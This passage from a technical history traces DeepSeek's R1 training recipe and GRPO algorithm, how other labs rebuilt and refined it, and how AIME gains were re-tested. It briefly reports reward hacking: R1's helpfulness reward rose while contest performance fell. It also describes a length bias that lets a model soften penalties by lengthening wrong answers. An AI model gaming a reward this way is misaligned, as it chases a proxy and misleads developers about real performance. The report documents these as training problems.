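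DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical and programming text, including reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning could therefore have made existing reasoning patterns longer and more frequent without having to create them.

DeepSeek then trained R1 in four stages. The table shows the model's score after each stage on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a test drawn from programming contests.

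| Stage | What DeepSeek did | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 17.1% |
| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions | 23.2% |
| 2. Reasoning training | Ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with a reward for staying in one language | 30.4% |
| 3. Rejection sampling | Generated many answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples | 33.2% |
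| 4. General training | Ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions and on requests scored by reward models | 34.4% |

Most of the readable solutions used in the first stage started as R1-Zero outputs. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and had people check the results. For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model rather than continuing to train the second-stage model, and fine-tuned it on the new samples, most of which the second-stage model had written. R1 is therefore partly a distillation of DeepSeek's own earlier models.

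Much of this extra work went into making a usable product. R1-Zero scored 53.6% on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to varied user requests, while R1 scored 92.3%. But R1-Zero did better on the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, scoring 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. A laboratory that only wanted a strong mathematics model could have skipped several stages.

The training stages also had to limit reward hacking, a problem familiar from RLHF. When DeepSeek-AI trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit, but they can't be used to grade a poem or a piece of advice, so DeepSeek still needed reward models for general requests.

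### GRPO and its origins

Reinforcement learning needs some measure, called the advantage, of whether an answer was better or worse than expected. PPO, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, usually calculates the advantage with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it uses a lot of memory. Long reasoning also makes the final reward harder to predict, because a model may write half a page towards a wrong answer and then correct the mistake.

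GRPO removes the value model. For each question it samples a group of answers, and answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

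If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. A model that almost never solves the training problems therefore has almost nothing to learn from, which is one reason the choice of questions and base model matters so much.

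GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. It divides the probability of an answer under the model being trained by its probability under the model that wrote it, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a set range. With a limit of 20%, for example, a correct answer brings no further gain after it becomes 1.2 times as likely as before. GRPO also keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model. PPO in RLHF usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, which can discourage long answers. The DeepSeek-AI team instead added the penalty separately and periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, so the model could move a long way from its starting point over thousands of steps.

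The recipe that the rest of the world copied from China in 2025 already contained a good deal of American work. DeepSeek first described GRPO in its February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, seven months before o1. The method for estimating drift came from John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, and vLLM, the software that generated R1's answers, came from researchers at Berkeley. DeepSeek also used R1's samples to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

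### Kimi k1.5 and independent discovery

Moonshot published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME and could also reason about images. Moonshot likewise decided against tree search, value models and reward models that grade individual steps. Its algorithm differs from GRPO, but it also compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. Moonshot put more emphasis on length, training with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and saving unfinished answers so that later training steps could continue them.

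Moonshot and DeepSeek could not have copied each other's January reports, so the similarity between k1.5 and R1 is good evidence that the two teams solved the remaining engineering problems separately. It is much weaker evidence that either would have done so without OpenAI. Both had seen o1's charts and had access to the same literature, including *DeepSeekMath*. The matching dates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that hears of a rival's plans can bring its own announcement forward. In the terms of Cottier's study, k1.5 and R1 are a multiple discovery of a workable recipe, but the idea of pursuing such a recipe had a common source.

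R1 is less special because Moonshot's k1.5 report, published the same day, also gave a detailed account of how to train a competitive reasoning model. However, Moonshot did not release k1.5's weights, so R1 was far easier for others to test, distil and build on.

### What peer review made public

DeepSeek submitted R1 to the journal *Nature*, which published the paper on 17 September 2025. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* says AI companies rarely open their models to outside scientists in this way. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face was one of the reviewers. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details and the kinds of training data it used, add information on safety, and describe the model in less human terms.

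Interconnects noted at the time that the January report lacked details of the training data and the reinforcement learning software, and said that DeepSeek added several rewards together without giving their scales. The later version gives the number of questions in each subject, the rules for rewarding answers, the main numerical settings and the design of the software. It also explains how DeepSeek made the cold-start examples and wrote test cases for programming problems.

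The cost of training was also new. The DeepSeek-AI team puts it at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, or a little over eight days on 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. Scientific American reports about $6 million more for the base model. Neither figure includes all the failed attempts and smaller experiments, which made up most of the computing cost in some of the GPT-3 projects. A follower with a good base model could afford the final run, but would probably need several times that amount to get it working.

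DeepSeek still did not release its full training data or training code, so outsiders can rebuild R1 from the description but cannot re-run the original training. The review also came too late to greatly affect how fast the recipe spread, because developers in several countries had published their own versions by September. Tunstall cited such attempts as a reason to think that "you can get very high performance" with pure reinforcement learning. The evidence on distillation bears on whether R1 also learned from OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denies copying for its reasoning examples.

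### From China to France and beyond

Mistral, a French company, released Magistral on 10 June 2025, less than five months after R1. The company trained the larger version, Magistral Medium, from its own Mistral Medium 3 by reinforcement learning alone, without using another developer's reasoning traces. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, which is strong evidence that the central technique works on a different company's model.

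Mistral removed GRPO's drift penalty, discarded groups in which every answer got the same reward, and measured the standard deviation over a larger batch instead of within each group. It also let unlikely answers gain probability faster, an idea it took from DAPO, a Chinese rebuild of the R1 recipe. To stop the model from mixing languages, Mistral translated a tenth of its problems into languages such as French, Spanish and Russian, and gave a small reward for answering in the language of the question.

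DeepSeek found that distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. Mistral later found the two about equal on the AIME for its 24-billion-parameter model, and got the best result by distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning. Mistral's result shows that size alone doesn't determine which method works better, but it doesn't refute DeepSeek's finding, because the base models, data and teachers all differed.

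Other developers adapted the recipe to what they already had.

| Model | Developer and date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft, United States, April 2025 | Fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, then ran GRPO briefly on about 6,000 mathematics problems |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, China, April 2025 | Kept a four-stage order but used the third stage to combine quick answers and long reasoning in one model |
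| EXAONE 4.0 | LG, South Korea, July 2025 | Removed the limit on update size and learned from groups with no correct answer |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, United States, November 2025 | Dropped the drift penalty and the division by standard deviation, and released data and code |
| Falcon-H1R | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates, January 2026 | Applied long worked examples and then GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture |

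Some of these developers also had their own lines of research. The Allen Institute, for instance, had trained Tulu 3 on problems with checkable answers before R1 came out. Its later models therefore combine its own methods with improvements that came back from China.

### What remains of the recipe in 2026

The basic loop is still recognisable in the 2026 reports that describe reasoning training. Falcon-H1R was trained in the familiar order, first on worked examples and then with GRPO. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai described in February 2026, also uses an algorithm based on GRPO. Z.ai ran separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent work and general requests, then used distillation to recover abilities that later stages had weakened.

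Many developers have since removed the drift penalty from the equation, and some no longer divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, which isn't obviously desirable. Developers still sample several answers, check them, and compare each with the others. Moonshot was doing the same thing in January 2025, so later uses of this practice were not necessarily copied from DeepSeek.

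DeepSeek itself later changed R1's order of stages. By DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, the company was training separate specialist models, distilling them into one, and combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. It reported spending more than 10% as much computing on post-training as on pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1 based on published costs. Reasoning training had also expanded from questions with short answers to long tasks in which the model writes code and uses tools, and much of the new engineering deals with tasks that take very different amounts of time to finish.

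This account covers only developers who describe their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough to show whether they train their reasoning models with methods similar to GRPO.

### A proof of possibility, or rivals already close?

One explanation for how quickly other laboratories caught up is that OpenAI had shown reasoning models were possible. The ingredients were available before September 2024, but nobody outside OpenAI had published a competitive result with them. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO on a small model and got modest gains. Even Tulu 3, published two months after o1-preview, typically ran reinforcement learning for hundreds of steps, according to Interconnects, whereas R1-Zero ran it for thousands. OpenAI's charts gave laboratories a reason to train for longer. R1-Zero's final run took only eight days, so DeepSeek had ample time to start after OpenAI's announcement.

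OpenAI also said that o1 used reinforcement learning and chain of thought, and that its performance kept improving with more computing power. A laboratory that had seen only o1's answers would have had to consider many more possibilities. But the description was still ambiguous enough that capable researchers spent the autumn building search trees.

The other explanation is that rivals were already close when OpenAI launched o1. DeepSeek had the algorithm, a large stock of checkable problems and years of experience with mathematics models. It also ran a successful experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, but the DeepSeek-AI team's wording leaves unclear whether the experiment took place before o1's launch or only the base model did. An earlier experiment would show that DeepSeek was on the way to R1 without OpenAI's help, while a later one would show only that an older model was good enough for the method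 to work.

The timing of R1 also fits this second explanation. DeepSeek released V3, which shares R1's base model, only in December 2024, and R1 followed within a month. Earlier attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models had failed on the AIME. DeepSeek may therefore have spent some of the four months after o1's announcement finishing a strong enough base model, which it would have built anyway.

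The Shanghai Jiao Tong group is a useful comparison because it had the same hint and started at once. It had no large reinforcement learning effort, gained eight points from journey learning, and then turned to distillation. Knowing that o1 existed was clearly not enough to reproduce it. Interconnects concluded that "new technical recipes normally aren’t moats", meaning that they give no lasting protection from competitors. That seems right for competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had strong base models, thousands of chips and teams used to training at scale.

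Most likely, OpenAI's o1 announcement prompted these companies to make reasoning their priority when they did, and the speed of their success depended on their existing strength. Without o1, DeepSeek or Moonshot would probably have found a similar recipe later. How much later depends largely on the date of the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment and on what both companies were running in the summer of 2024, but neither has published a dated record of that work.

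## Rebuilding experiments on the R1 recipe

DeepSeek's January 2025 report gave outsiders an algorithm, a rule for rewarding answers, an outline of the training stages, and a result on a model small enough for other laboratories to train. Using reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek had brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Alibaba offers the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for download, so other teams could start from the same weights, whereas the teams that tried to rebuild GPT-3 had to train a model from random values. But DeepSeek did not release its training questions or code, and the report left out many of the settings.

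### DAPO and the 17-point gap

The most informative attempt came from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, working with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported their results on 17 March, eight weeks after R1. The team's first run with plain GRPO reached only 30% on the AIME. They then made five changes, one after another, and ended at 50%.

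| Training set-up | AIME 2024 score | Failure that the change repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Leave truncated answers out of training | 36% | Noisy penalties |
| Raise the upper limit on updates | 38% | Entropy collapse |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% | Noisy penalties |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42% | Too little weight on long answers |
| Replace groups that carry no learning signal | 50% | Shrinking batches |
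| DeepSeek's reported result, for comparison | 47% | |

The noisy penalties come from the maximum answer length that every training run needs. By default, the team's system cut off answers at the maximum and penalised them, even if their reasoning was sound. Leaving such answers out added six points. The team later introduced a milder penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to a full point at 20,480, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

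Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. In the plain GRPO run, entropy fell quickly and the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical, which left little to compare. The team attributed this to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Under the usual 20% limit, there is no benefit to raising a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one update. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so likely tokens can become almost certain. The team raised the upper limit to 28% but kept the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

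An upper limit of 28% lets the unlikely token reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds. If a token rises to the limit each time the model writes and learns from a new batch of answers, it needs 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Plain GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns too little from good reasoning in long answers and is barely penalized for gibberish in them. Averaging over all the tokens in a group together added only one point, but it made training more stable.

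The largest gain, eight points, came from the last change, which discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full. Such groups give GRPO no training signal. As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so without this change each batch would hold fewer useful questions and the updates would become noisier. Yu and colleagues needed about half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but they reduced computing by less than that because the model also had to write the discarded answers.

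The team also built a set of 17,000 competition problems and rewrote them so every answer is a whole number. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version states that this answer has the form k − m√n and requires k + m + n instead, so the checking program only has to recognise 19. The sequence of scores does not isolate the effect of this data or of dropping GRPO's drift penalty.

### What the sequence of scores leaves open

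The eight-point gain from replacing useless groups was measured in a run that already had the other four changes. Each gain in the table might have been much larger or smaller if the team had made the changes in a different order. The gains also rest on one test of 30 problems, where one percentage point is less than a third of a problem. Averaging 32 attempts at each problem makes one trained model's score more stable, but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Gains of one to three points are therefore too small to rank the changes that brought them. The overall rise from 30% to 50% is much harder to attribute to chance.

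Yu and colleagues suspected that "critical training details may have been omitted" from DeepSeek's report. Their success shows that these five changes were sufficient for an experienced team, but not that DeepSeek had made the same ones. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that DeepSeek had solved at least one of the problems differently. DeepSeek set the update limit to 10, or 1,000%, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. A token with a probability of 0.01 could then rise to 0.11 in one update, and the lower limit had no effect. DeepSeek warns that a smaller value stops the model from learning from many tokens, which is close to the diagnosis in *DAPO*. The Qwen model may have had a different setting, but DeepSeek clearly knew that the limit mattered.

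Truncation may also have been less of a problem for DeepSeek. R1-Zero's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later, while the ByteDance model's limit was 20,480. A team that copied GRPO but set a lower limit would have run into a problem that the original developers rarely saw.

### Other rebuilds of the recipe

Other teams tried different parts of the recipe on different models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys many of these attempts.

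| Project | What the team did | Base or starting model | Training problems | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | PPO on a number puzzle | Qwen2.5-3B | Not listed in the survey | None listed |
| Open-R1 | Fine-tuning on solutions written by R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 | 36.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO with a reward for correct answers only | Qwen2.5-32B and nine others | About 8,000 | 27.2% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
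| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO without a drift penalty | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| Oat-Zero | GRPO without two of its divisions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 8,000 | 43.3% |
| DAPO | GRPO with five changes | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50% |

TinyZero was online by 24 January, four days after R1's release. Its model learned to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. This was a quick check that a small model could learn to reason from a simple reward, and it provides little evidence about hard mathematics.

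Open-R1, from Hugging Face, began with distillation, the easiest part of the recipe to rebuild. Its developers used R1 to generate two to four solutions to each of 220,000 mathematics problems, checked most of them by program, and found that training on a subset of 94,000 problems gave the best results. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored well below DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, which got 55.5%. Other teams did match DeepSeek's distillation at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported 72.6% for its model, and two teams that Zhang and colleagues list, AM and Light-R1, reached 72.7% and 73.0%. Distillation was fairly easy to rebuild once DeepSeek had released R1, since anyone could use it to generate new training data. Reinforcement learning was harder because it depended much more on details that only DeepSeek had.

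*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on the ByteDance team's starting point. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and a Beijing university applied GRPO with the same settings to ten base models. Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME rose from 4.5% to 27.2%. The researchers used fewer and easier training problems than ByteDance, but both groups used fairly plain GRPO and scored 17 to 20 points below DeepSeek. That makes it less likely that a simple mistake at ByteDance caused the gap.

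The choice of base model mattered even more than the recipe. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 0.5% to 13.1%, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2%, although its score on grade-school problems doubled from 39.7% to 79.2%. Zeng and colleagues also found that copying the format reward DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero could hurt weaker base models. These models struggled to earn the reward, and the strict format rule discouraged exploration and lowered their final performance. Problems that were too hard for the base model could also make training fail.

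Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun, slightly exceeded DeepSeek's 47% on the same base model with a different method. It kept PPO, with its value model, and set λ to 1, the value at which DeepSeek had found PPO almost as good as GRPO. It trained on its full set of problems for 1,100 steps and then on 13,000 hard ones. About 72,000 of its problems came mainly from Open-R1's collection, so one rebuild supplied data for another within weeks. The result also supports the view that no particular set of tricks was needed to fill in DeepSeek's missing details, because a quite different set worked too.

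### A length bias in the published formula

Four days after the ByteDance team published, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in Singapore criticised the same averaging step in GRPO for a different reason. Their paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the step favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. In the earlier example of eight answers with two correct, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58, which GRPO spreads over the answer's tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on its mistakes by making them longer.

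Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO matched plain GRPO's accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same length bias in separate experiments, where a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers.

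DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave steadily longer answers as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to think, but some of the growth may have come from the training formula. Zeng and colleagues found that answers grew longer in nine of their ten models, but most of the Qwen models did not check their work any more often than before training. In an older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the extra text was gibberish in several languages. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, however, went from almost never checking or revising its work to doing so in about half its answers. Reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, but answer length is a bad way to detect such changes.

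Starting scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of math problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% with the prompt that DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero. Training with DeepSeek's prompt would therefore show a large rise, but much of it would only restore an ability that the prompt had suppressed. The team also trained a smaller Qwen model with three different prompts, and all three versions could reach about 40%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained these base models on questions joined to their answers. If so, rebuilds on Qwen models make the recipe look more powerful than it is.

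The team trained its best model, Oat-Zero, in only 27 hours on eight A100 chips. Oat-Zero scored 43.3% on the AIME, or 13 of 30 problems, which suggests a single attempt at each. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model and got 40.0% with a single attempt per problem, but only 24.0% when they averaged 32 attempts. Oat-Zero's score is therefore not comparable with the ByteDance team's 50%, although lists of rebuilds often include such figures together.

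### The first hundred days

Zhang and colleagues list five projects that had exceeded the original 47% by the end of April, starting from the same Qwen base model. The highest score, 60.4%, came from VAPO, which restored PPO's value model and added two of the changes ByteDance had made to GRPO. Several teams also challenged DeepSeek's conclusion that small models do better with distillation than with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained its own 7-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone and reached 56.4%, slightly above the 55.5% of DeepSeek's distilled model. Because Xiaomi used a different base model, its result may reflect better pretraining as much as better reinforcement learning.

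The teams agreed most about data. They selected problems that a model solves some of the time and removed duplicates and questions without a checkable answer. They agreed much less about the algorithm. Removing truncated answers from training raised ByteDance's score by six points, but Skywork-OR1 found no lasting benefit from it once answers could run to 32,000 tokens. Most teams dropped the drift penalty, but two kept it and still reported large gains. One team found that PPO clearly beat GRPO, though only on logic puzzles.

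One would expect these disagreements if the effect of each repair depends on the rest of the set-up. For example, a fix for truncated answers makes little difference when few answers hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the competing algorithms do not differ greatly in theory. However, their list of training results covers competitive projects, and teams whose rebuilds failed had little reason to publish, so the list cannot show what share of attempts succeeded.

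### Do small runs predict large ones?

Most rebuilds used small models and short runs, so their lessons might not have held for a company with far more computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta. They fitted the results of each training run to a curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ]

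R₀ is the score at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the maximum score the run approaches. M is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The scores come from 1,000 problems held out from the training set.

Two of the batch sizes that Khatri and colleagues tried show why short runs can mislead. With 768 answers per batch, the fitted ceiling is A = 0.61, with M = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. With 2,048 prompts per batch, the ceiling is A = 0.645, with M = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70. According to the formula, the first run has made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the second only 15%. A team that stopped there would choose the small batch, even though the large one has the higher ceiling.

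Fitting a curve works better than comparing scores at an early stopping point. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run to closely predict the score at 100,000, but that is only twice as long. A university group with 200 GPU-hours can't use the method to choose a recipe for a run 500 times as long, and Khatri's team discards roughly the first 1,500 because early results fit the curve poorly.

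Their tests also show how much the order of changes matters. When they added improvements to a simple baseline, doing the last step of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing that precision from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, hardly changed the ceiling. Replacing ByteDance's loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, with one from the Chinese company MiniMax also brought a large gain when they were building up from the baseline, but switching back within the finished recipe mostly slowed learning. Removing the change credited with eight points from the ByteDance recipe might likewise make a much smaller difference.

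Some findings from the small rebuilds held up. The plain GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the share of truncated answers rose, which fits ByteDance's diagnosis. Dropping groups with no learning signal raised the performance ceiling, as did increasing the upper limit on updates, up to a point. But Dr. GRPO's second correction made little difference. Khatri and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all performed about equally.

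In 2026 a team from Ant Group and Renmin University in China trained a trillion-parameter model in the style of R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took only a few changes to the basic method, and that the model learned faster and reached a higher level than a 104-billion-parameter version. The team used MiniMax's approach to the update limit, which caps the weight of a token whose probability has moved too far but still lets the token contribute to the update. ByteDance's higher limit addresses the same problem.

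At the start of training, Tang and colleagues did not divide by answer length, because the base model wrote short answers and they wanted longer ones. Answers then grew so long that training became unstable, partly because the software that writes answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch built up. The team had the model produce shorter solutions, retrained the base model on them, and restored the division by length for the next stage. Liu and colleagues had removed this division as a bias, but at a trillion parameters it helped limit answer length. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, treats Dr. GRPO as a repair for runs whose answers get longer without getting better, which seems sensible.

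### Training software as a route

ByteDance released its recipe as a paper and working code, along with the 17,000 problems. The code builds on verl, an open-source library that coordinates writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. Someone in another country who already used verl could run the whole recipe, then swap in a different base model or data set. With only the paper, they would have had to write and debug each of the five changes, without the minor choices that the code includes and the paper leaves out. The history of RLHF shows that an error as small as the wrong padding token can spoil that kind of work.

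Nobody has measured how much time shared code saves, but ByteDance's changes spread quickly. Xiaomi used two of them within about six weeks, and Mistral in France adopted the higher update limit within three months. By October 2025, Khatri and colleagues included that limit in their baseline because it had become a default. These large companies may well have taken the ideas from the paper and written their own code. The Meta researchers had to adapt the recipe anyway. In their system, drawing new questions to replace useless groups left some machines waiting for others, so they used a larger batch and dropped those groups. Shared code probably saves the most time for universities and small companies, which rarely have their own training software.

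Libraries spread mistakes in the same way. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in verl and Hugging Face's TRL, and found that all five divided the loss by answer length, a step that isn't in PPO's published formula. The error was older than GRPO and may have come from pretraining software, where texts have a fixed length and the division does no harm. It also weakens some of the early evidence about R1. Open-Reasoner-Zero and an earlier project by the SimpleRL-Zoo group both reported that answers grew longer under PPO, which seemed to confirm DeepSeek's finding with a different algorithm. But both used code with the length bias, so their results were less independent of DeepSeek's than they seemed.

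### Did partial disclosure slow followers or improve the recipe?

DeepSeek's omissions delayed other teams. ByteDance had plenty of chips and experienced staff, yet its first attempt fell 17 points short. The delay was at most the eight weeks between R1's release and ByteDance's paper, and the team would have spent part of that time training and writing even with full instructions. StepFun's team also passed 47% by the end of March. Less experienced groups would probably have waited longer if ByteDance had not released its code.

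It is less clear that the omissions improved the recipe. ByteDance's changes are the best example of how they might have. The team looked for faults in GRPO because its model had fallen short, and if DeepSeek had published its update limit of 10 in January, perhaps nobody would have tested 28%. But Liu and colleagues in Singapore found the length bias they corrected by studying a formula that DeepSeek had published in full.

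Full disclosure also led to quick improvements. Xiaomi, Mistral and Meta all built on ByteDance's published methods, and ScaleRL consists entirely of existing techniques, including MiniMax's loss function and a way of generating text and training at the same time that Mistral had also used. Followers would probably have improved on R1 whatever DeepSeek disclosed, because their different models, data and computing systems exposed different weaknesses. If DeepSeek had published the missing settings, they could have started working on those weaknesses several weeks earlier.

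## Re-testing experiments on reported gains

Most groups that rebuilt or extended the R1 recipe reported AIME scores as evidence of success, and many started from Alibaba's Qwen models. A score on 30 problems can vary widely by chance, and almost any method can look good if the base model has already seen those problems. Several teams therefore checked the reported gains, some by retesting released models under equal conditions and others by repeating the training with uninformative rewards. Many gains shrank or disappeared. R1's central finding, that rewarding correct answers improves a base model's reasoning, held up much better than the refinements that followed it.

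### A common test for published models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 open-weight models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The developers' own scores were hard to compare because they had used at least seven evaluation programs, set answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and averaged scores over one to 64 attempts per problem.

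To see how much such choices matter, the team took a smaller group of models and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices as the model writes. Temperature sets how random those choices are, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. The computing cluster's effect is the most surprising, since the weights and settings were the same on all five clusters. Different chips and software libraries can produce slightly different numbers, and over thousands of tokens these differences can lead the model to a different answer.

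For the main comparison, the team rented one type of chip from a public cloud service, used one evaluation program and chose the best settings for each model. It averaged scores over ten runs on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

### How much 30 problems can show

If a model has probability p of solving a problem drawn at random, the standard error of its score on N problems is

√[p(1 − p) ÷ N]

At 30% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.21 ÷ 30), or about 8.4 percentage points, which is equivalent to two and a half problems. The 95% range runs from roughly 14% to 46%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 problems.

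Part of this uncertainty comes from the model's random choices, and part from having only 30 problems. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i, the square of the standard error splits into

[average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ] ÷ N

Repeated runs shrink only the term on the left. A model that solves only the same nine of 30 problems in every run would always score 30%, but its score on a new set of 30 problems would still be uncertain by 8.4 points.

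Most models fall between these extremes. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME in the re-test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the formula, the total standard error of a single run is about 8.3 points, and the choice of problems alone would give about 6.7. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run part to 1.5 points, but the total only falls to 6.9. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both.

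Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is hard to accept as a standard deviation. If a model gives one independent answer to each of 30 fixed problems, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points, and none of the team's final AIME 2024 results has one above 8.9. The 15-point figure is more plausibly the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

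Error bars from repeated runs often omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, note that their intervals apply only to a fixed set of 90 programming problems.

### Which gains held up

The table gives each model's gain over its starting point in the re-test, in percentage points. The 2025 problems are the better guide because they are newer, so developers had less chance to train on them or tune methods to them.

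| Starting model | Method | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | Open-RS2 (reinforcement learning) | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| | STILL-3 (reinforcement learning) | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| | FastCuRL (reinforcement learning) | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR (reinforcement learning) | +10.0 | −0.9 |
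| | Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo (reinforcement learning) | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1 (supervised fine-tuning) | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| | OpenThinker (supervised fine-tuning) | +18.2 | +18.7 |

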